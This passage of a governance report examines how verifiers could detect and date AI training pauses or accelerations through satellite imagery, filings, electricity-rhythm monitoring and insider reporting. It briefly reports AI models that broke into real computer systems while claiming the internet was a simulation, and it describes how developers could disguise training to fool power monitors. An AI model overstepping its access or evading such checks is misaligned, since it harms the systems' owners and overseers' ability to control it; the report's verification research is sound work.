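| Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | 33 days | 16 days |
| Forgone in two idle weeks | 4×10²⁶ FLOP | 9×10²⁶ FLOP |

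Most of the difference comes from the speed per chip. Epoch AI counts calculations on 8-bit numbers, which it believes most frontier training runs now use. Chips do more precise 16-bit arithmetic at about half that speed, and using that slower speed would bring Abilene's chips close to the illustrative figure. The share of peak speed that training achieves matters just as much. At 15 per cent, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume, the imaginary site would need 77 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and Abilene would need 38.

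If either site sat idle for two weeks, the unused compute would roughly equal or exceed that of the largest known training run. Satellite photographs could easily miss the whole pause, since the images behind Epoch AI's Abilene timeline are two to four months apart. At the rates in the table, OpenAI could complete a run of Grok 4's size at Abilene in a little over a week, so a whole run could also begin and end between two images.

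Outsiders can't work backwards from the finished model to detect a pause either. Suppose the developer of a 1 GW site spends 60 days on a run and later reveals the model's total compute. The total would be 1.8×10²⁷ FLOP without a stop and 1.4×10²⁷ with a two-week stop. But if the verifier's estimate of the site's power could be off by a factor of 1.4, the expected total without a stop could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5×10²⁷, a range that includes both figures. These estimates also assume that the developer uses the whole site for one run, which outsiders usually can't check because contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret.

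### Accounts, contracts and power

Corporate traces take longer to appear, but some identify the developer, which a photograph of a rented building may not. The lags below are rough judgements based mostly on events in 2026.

| Trace | Decision it fits best | Lag behind the decision | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosures in securities filings | Pause or termination | One to five months, for a company that reports quarterly | Cautious lawyers; a delay for commercial reasons |
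| Spending on research compute | Acceleration | Three to twelve months | Dearer chips; more experiments |
| Computing contracts | Acceleration | Weeks to many months, but often before the chips arrive | Customer demand |
| Power purchases and on-site turbines | Acceleration | A few months, often before the chips arrive | Capacity for tenants; a slow grid connection |
| Hiring and staff transfers | Any of the three | Days to five months | Reorganisation; the planned end of a run |
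| Release dates | Acceleration | Several months; no trace if the model stays private | Small updates; cheaper versions; longer testing |
| Jumps in measured capability | Acceleration | Several months | Better methods; copying a rival; a change in the test |

A securities filing probably gave the first public sign of Anthropic's November delay. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft. Amodei later said pretraining was originally due to start in November. If both statements concern the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it by 26 October, and investors could read about it before the planned start. The headline's "halts" was wrong, because pretraining had not started.

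This is still a disclosure by the developer, and Anthropic made it because it was selling shares. Private companies and state projects don't have to make such disclosures. Listed companies in the US report each quarter, roughly six weeks after it ends, but they need to include only what matters to investors, so they might never report a two-week pause.

Spending figures are too coarse to show a short pause. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. If Anthropic had stopped its final training runs for two weeks and used the chips to serve customers, about $46 million would have moved from research costs to serving costs. This assumes those runs took 10 per cent of research compute, as Denain and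 Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024. The shift would have raised the cost of serving customers by 2 per cent, in a year when that cost had more than doubled.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's spending before it publishes the figures. Using press reports from December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, a total of $6.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the total in the prospectus was $7.3 billion. The estimate was close, but an annual total doesn't show when during the year the money was spent.

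A pause may not show up in spending at all, because developers commit to paying for compute long before they use it. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic contracts worth about $800 billion, some running to 2036, with capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the chips.

The same commitments make contracts good evidence of growth. A developer planning a much larger run has to secure chips well in advance, and the amounts are too big to stay out of the news for long. But Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, so a contract shows that the company will have more compute without showing that it will train sooner. Even a public filing can leave out important details, and IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's omitted the total of its commitments.

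Rapid growth is also normal in this industry, so it doesn't by itself indicate a new decision. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, and Epoch AI estimates 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. That is roughly a tripling each year, which looks like a steady pace. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To detect acceleration, a verifier needs to find a developer growing faster than these rates, or faster than its own contracts implied.

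Power supplies can show that a developer is in a hurry. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The local utility had publicly stated how much power the site was getting, how much more xAI had requested and when the utility expected to provide it. Turbines are an awkward way to power a data centre, so a company that runs them probably wants its chips working before the grid can supply them. This is decent evidence of accelerated building, but it doesn't reveal what the chips will do or whether a tenant will be using them.

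### Staff, releases and jumps in capability

Moving staff takes them away from other work, so a transfer can be good evidence that a company has changed its priorities. Around the November delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior team leaders. Outsiders know this only because Amodei said so. The second group was about 2 per cent of the company, which had about 5,300 employees in September, and people who keep their employer and perhaps their job title leave little public evidence of a move. The transfers of April 2026 took four to five months to become public.

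Hiring is easier to track because developers advertise jobs, but it mostly reflects plans for a year or more ahead. A developer can pause a run without withdrawing any advertisements, and it may recruit pretraining engineers to replace those who left.

Exact release dates are public, but faster releases could mean that a developer has sped up training or that it is improving old models cheaply. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of each task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A new version number doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a new training run.

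Releases are even worse evidence about pauses, because the models coming out now were trained months ago. Anthropic kept releasing models during the autumn of 2026, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions both these releases and the postponed pretraining. An outsider judging by releases would have thought the company was still training at full speed. A gap in releases can also wrongly suggest a pause in training. Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models at the end of November, but a gap after that would not have meant that it had stopped all training.

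An unexplained jump in a model's abilities might reveal a larger or earlier training run than outsiders expected, but it can be hard to agree that a jump has happened. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared two measurements. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August. METR's November estimate that the pace had doubled supports Anthropic's reading, but it drew on internal data.

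Even an undisputed jump in capability could have several causes. The developer might have found a better training method, handed more of its research to AI, or trained its model on a rival's outputs (distillation). The Institute for Progress cites an industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to the American lead. If that is right, a Chinese developer could produce a startling improvement without an unusually large training run. A developer can also keep its best model private, which leaves outsiders with no jump to measure.

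### Why expansion shows and short pauses don't

These traces are well suited to detecting acceleration because chips, buildings and electricity take a long time to obtain. A developer that wants to train at much larger scale usually has to start arranging for them a year or more ahead, and it needs the cooperation of suppliers, lenders, utilities and local officials, any of whom may publish something. New construction, large contracts and hurriedly arranged power supplies are the best evidence of acceleration, especially when all three belong to the same developer. More frequent model releases add a little evidence, but they come much later.

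But a developer can also accelerate by reassigning chips it already has. If final runs take only about a tenth of research compute, a company could double the size of its next run by moving another tenth from experiments. It would need no new building or contract, and the site would give off as much heat as before. Starting a run a month early would leave even less evidence. Outsiders would find these decisions about as hard to detect as a pause.

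The pauses of 2026 were too short for almost any of these methods to detect. OpenAI's lasted about two weeks or less, and Anthropic's lasted several weeks. Satellite images can date a new building to within a month or two if the owner says enough about it publicly. Financial accounts cover three months at a time, and model releases reflect work done a few months earlier. Thermal satellites could eventually be fast enough, and they might detect a pause if the developer switched its chips off, but developers with paying customers waiting have little reason to do that.

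A pause of six months or more would probably be easier to detect, because the developer would begin to make choices that cost money, such as leaving options on new sites unused, missing a generation of releases, or giving up chips. At Anthropic, the contract to watch is with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that includes xAI. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice, investors would hear of it fairly quickly. Anthropic might have cancelled because it no longer needed the chips for training, or because it had found cheaper ones.

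## Telling training from other computing by its electricity use

A fast electricity meter might show whether a data centre's chips are training a model or answering customers, whereas a thermal satellite image can show only that the data centre is hot. When thousands of chips train one model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that ordinary inference lacks. Researchers have used this rhythm and related signals to identify training with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but so far only on small numbers of chips or in simulation.

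### Why training has a rhythm

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is over. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain that the calculation takes much more power than the communication, so the power use of the whole group rises and falls with every step.

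A training cluster's power draw can swing widely. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) lists an H100's power draw as 700 watts at full load and about 100 watts when idle. If 100,000 H100s went idle at once, the load on the grid would fall by 66.7 MW, including losses in the power supplies. The paper also reports measured swings that repeat at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds.

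Some evidence from real sites suggests that the swings in power use reach the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. It reports that when a single pretraining job takes up most of the chips in a cluster, the swings of individual chips add up to large swings for the whole data centre. In Virginia, the power company Dominion found a rhythm of about 0.4 cycles a second in a year of records from its grid sensors. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the rhythm came from the data centres' workload switching between high and low power, though engineers first took it for a stability problem.

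Inference also makes power use fluctuate, but irregularly. A system that serves customers adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing.

The difference is easiest to see in a power spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation happens at each frequency. A steady cycle produces a narrow peak at one frequency, called a line, while irregular fluctuation is spread over a broad band. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), inference fluctuates more than training overall, but no frequency stands out nearly as much as in training.

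### A model of the power, and a test

Kimpson and colleagues borrow a simple model of training from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each step lasts *T* seconds and has two phases. The chips calculate for a fraction *ρ* of the step and communicate for the rest:

power = *P* for the first *ρT* seconds

power = (1 − *d*) × *P* for the remaining (1 − *ρ*)*T* seconds

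Here *P* is the peak power and *d* is the size of the drop. Ko and Zhu take their values from published measurements. Calculation fills 55 to 80 per cent of each step, power drops by about 30 per cent during communication, and training runs at 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. The full model adds random variation to the length and power of each phase.

The height of the line follows from the standard formula for a wave of this shape:

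amplitude = (2*dP*/π) × sin(π*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.3, the amplitude is about 0.15*P*. So the power draw of a training job that peaks at 100 MW would swing about 15 MW above and below its average roughly once a second, which is a very large signal for an electricity meter.

The line's frequency also changes, which is a harder problem. Because every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, one overheating chip or congested cable can lengthen the steps for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a sound whose pitch drifts.

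The test decides between two explanations of a five-minute recording. One is that the site is running the inference it declared, alongside a few small training jobs. The other is that a large training run has taken the place of the inference. The method cuts the recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measures how far each frequency stands above the typical level in its slice. It then looks for the best path through the slices:

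*V* = (total height along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) ÷ number of slices

A real line gives a high *V* because it stays bright from one slice to the next and drifts only slowly. Inference gives a lower *V* because random fluctuations don't stay bright for long along any slowly changing path. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the value that only 1 per cent of simulated inference recordings exceed. In one example, the threshold was about 0.91 and an inference recording scored 0.73.

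### From one chip to a whole site

The strongest experimental evidence comes from single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, of 17 language models, each in training and inference, and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not encountered.

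A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so this result does not depend on the rhythm described above. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute much of it to a brief dip in power at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits the update, and inference has no similar dip. A meter on a whole building would probably miss this detail, so the 97 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a site meter could achieve.

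*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a wider range of hardware and needed no probe. Nvidia chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, and the researchers collected nine such readings once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to a B200, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier distinguished training from other computing with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-training recordings. It was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on each type of chip that was not used to develop it.

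There is a physical reason to expect this to generalise. Working out how to change the parameters takes twice as much calculation as running the model, so training takes about three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. But a developer that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if hardware protects the readings from tampering. A cloud company monitoring its tenants faces less risk of false readings, because the tenants don't control the underlying system.

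Kimpson and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a meter that the verifier owns, attached where power enters a rack or building. In their simulations, at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the test caught all undisguised training runs unless the rhythm of their power use drifted very widely, and even then it caught at least 96 per cent. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift.

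The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging is just as damaging. If a step takes one second and the meter averages over one second, every reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase, and the rhythm disappears. (Two readings a second is also slightly optimistic. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4.)

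Such a meter is not unusual, but developers may not record power use often enough themselves. At Meta's site, the power supplies in each rack average their readings over one second, and Meta logs a value only every few seconds, so a verifier who asked for existing data would probably get a record that doesn't show the rhythm of training.

### What happens when the developer hides the training

Disguising training makes it harder to detect but uses some of the developer's compute. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of disguised training in their hardest cases. In the site simulations, the most effective disguise hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings.

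A frontier run lasts for weeks, however, so the verifier can combine evidence from many recordings. Kimpson and colleagues compare each recording's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference recordings. If a share *p* of those score at least as high, the recording contributes a factor of 1 ÷ (2√*p*). The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

A recording that beats all 5,000 multiplies the product by about 35, so two such recordings are enough to raise an alarm. A middling recording, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies it by about 0.7. This rule keeps the false alarm rate for a whole run at about 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches.

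With this rule, the verifier still caught at least 87 per cent of disguised runs within a day. The most effective disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, and another needed 267 per cent more. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises cut training speed on a real chip by 28 to 69 per cent.

These figures are encouraging for verifiers, but the first two costs come from training a model with 30 million parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Also, in 25 of the 200 simulated runs under the most effective disguise, the evidence did not build up over time, so the verifier could have watched for months without an alarm.

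### Why total energy is a weaker guide

It might seem simpler to ignore the rhythm and add up the electricity. Every calculation uses energy, so the total should limit how much calculation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined this idea and found that the limit is loose. They write a chip's power as

*power* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The verifier knows only the power. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for arithmetic at the same precision. So 200 watts of calculation could mean 91 trillion operations a second or 182 trillion.

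The researchers summarise the problem in one number, *β*, which is the largest amount of hidden calculation that the energy record cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in that time. They showed on a real chip that a developer could hide at least 0.41, and calculated that *β* is no higher than 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden calculation can use less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster than the kind the developer declared.

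A verifier could lower *β* to 0.059 if it could rerun the declared work on its own chips, observe the developer's clock speed, and assume that any hidden work resembled the language-model calculations the researchers measured. But no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use, and rerunning the work helps very little without that information.

The imaginary 1 GW site from earlier could do about 8.6×10²⁵ operations a day if every chip ran at its peak speed. If the single-chip results held for the whole site, a *β* of 0.41 would allow a hidden run of Grok 4's size in about two weeks, and a *β* of 0.059 would allow one in a little over three months. A verifier who knew only the site's total energy use could therefore miss an entire frontier run. These figures are rough and only illustrative, because the research does not extend its limits from one chip to a whole site.

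The two papers by Kimpson and colleagues are compatible. The rhythm of a site's power use helps show whether it is training, while the total energy used is supposed to show how much calculation it did. The first is much easier to determine with a power meter.

### Dating a stop, a restart or an expansion

The detection studies test whether training is happening. A verifier interested in decisions can repeat the same test to find out when that changes. If the rhythm in a site's electricity use disappears, training there has ended. If it returns, training has restarted, and if it grows, training may have expanded.

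Electricity recordings could date a stop in training very precisely. If a verifier tested a site every five minutes and declared a stop after six recordings in a row without a rhythm, it would declare the stop half an hour late. If the test missed the rhythm in 4 per cent of recordings during training, and the misses were independent, six misses in a row would happen about four times in a billion. Real misses would come in clusters, so false alarms would be more common than that, but the verifier could wait a few hours for more certainty and still date the stop far more precisely than with satellite images taken months apart.

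The best evidence on timing comes from Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200. He gave the monitor examples only of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text), and it raised an alarm at anything else. The other studies taught their monitors what training looks like. During a day of testing, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds from the first training step.

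That result is impressive but needs qualifying. For 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when training began, so the monitor did not identify when they started. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes. The results are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour while a chip is serving customers.

An alarm from this monitor also means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. An inspector who plans to follow up every alarm may accept that, but it is not enough to date a training decision.

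The monitor also depends heavily on its examples of permitted work. When the examples came from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. With one flawed set of examples, it missed all 188 episodes and did not flag permitted work either, so the lack of alerts was falsely reassuring. Kimpson recommends that verifiers supervise the recording of the examples and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training.

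Changes in the rhythm have several possible causes, even when the verifier dates them correctly:

| Change at the site | Decision it might date | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The rhythm disappears | Pause or termination | The planned end of a run; a fault; a move to another site; new equipment that smooths the power |
| It returns at the same frequency | Restart of a paused run | A new run with a similar set-up |
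| It returns at a different frequency | Start of a new run | The old run on a different number of chips |
| It grows stronger | Expansion | Longer communication phases; less smoothing |
| It never appears | Postponed start | Training elsewhere; a kind of training with no clear rhythm |

The frequency of the rhythm in electricity use could help distinguish a pause from a termination, which is one of the hardest distinctions to make. It depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware and how the developer divides the work among chips. If the rhythm returns at its old frequency after two weeks, the developer has probably resumed the old run. This is only suggestive, because most runs fall within a narrow range of frequencies and two could easily coincide. It also can't help on the day the run stops, when the verifier most wants to know whether it was paused or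 ended.

Expansion is harder to measure than a stop. If a developer doubles the number of synchronised chips, the swing in their power use should roughly double, but it also depends on how long the chips spend communicating and how far their power falls, both of which can change with a software update. Total power is no more reliable, because it can rise without new chips or a new run. Ardestani and colleagues describe how Meta raised the power limit on each installed chip by 6 per cent, from 960 to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by only 2 to 3 per cent.

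None of these measurements contains a reason. The meter gives a date that a verifier can compare with other evidence.

### Where a power meter would mislead

The main weakness of the site-level results is that nobody has tested them on a real site. Kimpson and colleagues generated all their recordings from models. The training model is based on published measurements, and Ko and Zhu report that its output resembles public power records, though they could not check it against data from whole sites because companies keep that data private. The inference model is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not compared it with measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false alarm rate will be higher than 1 per cent.

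Some inference is more regular. A developer that evaluates a model on thousands of questions, or uses it to write training data, may do so in large synchronised batches. Servers that only read customers' prompts can also settle into a cycle. A chip's own power management can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues found one on an A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. Dominion's rhythm of 0.4 cycles a second falls in the same range, so frequency alone would not show which kind of cycle it was.

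The power controls should matter less at large sites. The combined swing in power draw of *N* chips grows roughly with √*N* if they fluctuate independently, but with *N* if they are synchronised. For 10,000 chips, the difference is a factor of 100. Batch inference is a more serious problem because, like training, it can be synchronised.

A developer with nothing to hide may also smooth out the rhythm in its site's power use, because power companies don't want it. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, a large American utility, limits a site's fluctuations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* puts the main wave from 100,000 H100s at about 25 MW, so a developer with a cluster that size would have to reduce it. A remaining wave of 10 MW might still be easy to detect, but Meta reports that smoothing completely removed the training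 pulses from one of its large clusters. As such smoothing becomes common, a missing rhythm will become poor evidence that a site has stopped training.

Training with slow steps can also fall outside the test's range. Kimpson and colleagues search between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but a run with ten-second steps, which *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* treats as normal, has its main frequency at 0.1 cycles a second. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer recordings.

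The verifier also needs access to the site. Putting a probe on each chip's cable at a site like Abilene would take hundreds of thousands of probes, plus inspectors to protect them. A single meter at the building's power input is far more practical, but the developer or the building's owner still has to let the verifier install it. A state project would have little reason to agree outside a treaty.

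The local utility might offer a way round this. Many grid sensors take 30 or 60 readings a second, which is more than fast enough for the test. Grid operators' ordinary monitoring is much slower, but it may still help. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes a method for detecting when several data centres' loads move together. The method calculates the share of the variation across *N* substations that a single pattern can explain. For independent loads the baseline is 1/*N*, or a third for three substations, and a much higher share suggests that something is coordinating them. This could help identify a training run spread over several sites, but the paper tested the method only on a grid simulator, and a shared pattern would not prove that the sites were training.

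Measuring from the grid also creates a new source of error. Data centres switch to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips, and Cheerla points out that this can look identical to a drop in computing. On 22 July 2026, a single fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup supplies. The fault came in the same month that security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic were about to lead to real pauses. A verifier with only grid data might have concluded that dozens of data centres had stopped work at once, when the chips may have carried on as before.

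### The problem of reinforcement learning

The rhythm in electricity use comes from synchronised training, and pretraining is the clearest example. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it is inference, and generating the model's attempts at tasks can take much longer than updating its parameters.

From outside, an RL run might therefore look like long stretches of inference with short bursts of training. If the developer uses separate chips for the two parts, only a small share of the site might produce a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that their test still worked when the main run took as little as a fifth of the load, so it might detect some RL. But that result assumes ordinary synchronised training. None of the three detection studies includes RL among its undisguised workloads, so it is unknown how well a power meter can recognise RL.

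This gap is serious because the pauses that developers disclosed in 2026 mostly concerned RL, which is largely inference. If a company had used the freed chips to answer customers' requests, which is also inference, a site meter might have recorded little change.

Electricity monitoring is much better suited to Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. If the company starts the run in January at a site with a suitable meter, and the power draw is not smoothed, a verifier could probably date the start to within an hour. The meter readings would not show what the original plan was.

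## Employees, inspectors and records

A verifier would have to ask someone who knew the plan, or read a document that set it out, to learn that Anthropic had first planned its postponed training run for November. Employees and documents are the only direct evidence of a decision, since buildings, bills and electricity use show what people did after deciding.

### What insiders know that instruments can't measure

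Suppose a verifier obtains the message ordering a frontier run to stop. The message might give the reason, such as a failed safety test or a broken network switch. It would also identify who gave the order. A stop ordered by the chief executive probably reflects a change in the company's plans, unlike an engineer's stop to replace a faulty chip. The message might also include a date or condition for resuming, which would distinguish a pause from a termination. For an acceleration, the most useful document is the earlier schedule that the company has since abandoned.

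Direct evidence can still be false, because a developer could forge a schedule or backdate a real one. A convincing forgery would also require altering job logs, chip bookings, calendars and emails, and relying on everyone who had seen the originals to keep quiet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point about financial audits in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, noting that forgery is harder if employees can safely report it. Small forgeries are the most dangerous. If training started in January as planned, changing the planned date to the previous November would make it look as though the company had paused for two months. A company that wants to look cautious has a motive to do this. Copies that the verifier collected before the decision are therefore much stronger evidence than copies it requests afterwards.

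Honest witnesses can be wrong too, even about events that their own company recorded in detail. In three incidents, Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems. On 30 July 2026, the company described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet was a simulation. After more thorough tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had misread the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Its first search had also covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. An engineer who heard about a pause second-hand could easily make a worse mistake. Verifiers would do better to ask employees what they did and what instructions they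 received than to ask what the company decided.

A missing document is weak evidence of concealment, because some decisions are never written down. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects researchers to leave a paper trail because their work is difficult and they benefit from recording it. Stopping a large run should also leave records, since somebody has to release the chips and reassign the staff. But leaders can discuss their reasons aloud, and postponing a run that has not started may require no instructions. There may also be no decision to record, as when a pause becomes permanent without anyone deciding to end the run.

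### Ways of reaching people and papers

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with an international ban on certain AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for monitoring declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Most concern activities, such as running a forbidden experiment. Seven could also help establish that a decision was made, because they give the verifier access to people or records.

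Whistleblowing is at the top of Scher's list of ways to detect covert projects. He proposes secure and anonymous channels, strong incentives, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. His model for the incentives is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which under the Dodd-Frank Act pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. This model works less well for decisions than for violations, because a company that lawfully pauses or speeds up its training pays no penalty that could fund a reward. Such rewards would mainly help when a developer had lied about a decision or broken an agreement.

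Interviewers can ask researchers directly whether and when a run is due to resume, without waiting for someone to come forward. Scher suggests that officials from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from a foreign inspector, but it also puts an official in the room whose government might be hiding something. Scher also lists polygraphs, which scientists have not established as reliable for screening, and thinks even weak results might prompt further investigation.

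Two of the mechanisms rely on intelligence gathering, one to watch known developers and the other to search for unknown ones. Agencies can intercept messages, trace payments for chips and recruit sources. This is the only approach here that could reveal a decision before anyone has acted on it and without the developer's cooperation. However, Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify the findings, so a government could be certain that a rival had resumed training and still fail to persuade its allies.

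A much cheaper option is to have employees sign statements. Scher suggests that at least five people from different divisions periodically declare that no banned research is "active or planned". The word "planned" makes this one of the few mechanisms in the catalogue that covers intentions. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks such statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would be especially weak for verifying decisions, because all five people could sign honestly if the leadership hadn't told them about a decision. A true statement could also be out of date after the next board meeting.

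Developers could keep records of important activities and give inspectors selected ones on request. Scher mentions meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, which inspectors could compare with the products the company releases. A cryptographically signed ledger could make it harder to rewrite the company's code history. He considers records weaker evidence than resident auditors would provide, but easier for companies to accept. An inspector has to know what to ask for, which is difficult if the decision is secret.

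Resident auditors would work full-time inside the developer but answer to the verifier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The main advantage of residents in identifying a pause is that they would already be there before it began, so an auditor who saw the November schedule in September would not need to reconstruct it in December.

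Scher judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. This seems true for verifying training decisions too, since a secret project won't admit auditors or answer requests for records. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of code and of what models are asked to do. Such checks suit a ban on research, which often shows up in code, but a program that reads only code would not detect that leaders had moved a start date. He ranked the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, and nobody has tested most of them on an AI developer.

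### How many people would have to keep quiet

Baker and colleagues rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, leaving out many data-centre and supplier staff. If each person who knows a secret has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

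1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance (*q*) of revealing it, a secret known to 287 people would have a 94 per cent chance of coming out, and one known to ten people about a 10 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because colleagues influence one another and a company can choose loyal people for sensitive work.

By this calculation, outsiders are more likely to detect a hidden run than the decision behind it. Hundreds of people may notice that the chips are busy, but only a few executives and managers may know the reason and the plan. The people who run the computing cluster could report that a run had stopped without knowing whether it would resume. AI may shrink both groups. As it takes over engineering work, developers will need fewer people for each run, though Baker and colleagues expect some to remain as leaders, data-centre staff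 and overseers.

Employees also need a way to talk safely. Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose employer or government controls their computer or has a camera behind their desk. Baker and colleagues propose requiring the developer to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the verifier has secured, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer. Every visit would last the same amount of time, whether or not someone reported a violation.

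During the visit, the employee would use a closely supervised computer to read what the developer had declared about their work and answer questions, agreed on by both sides, about whether it was accurate. Representatives of both sides would be present but unable to see the screen or keyboard, so the verifier would not learn trade secrets from the declaration and the developer would not see the employee's answers. A developer might send impostors or leave out people who knew too much. The verifier could check job histories and test whether visitors had the knowledge their roles required, and the impostors themselves might report the deception.

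This design would need little change to cover decisions. The declaration could give the date of a pause, the runs affected, the person who ordered it and the condition for resuming. An engineer might be able to confirm only the date and the runs, while a manager might be able to confirm the rest. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say their effectiveness is unclear because a determined developer might keep a secret within a small, loyal group.

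### What developers must report by law

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and the main American laws on frontier AI require developers to report on models, risks and accidents, but not on decisions to speed up, pause or end training. The required reports sometimes reveal such decisions indirectly.

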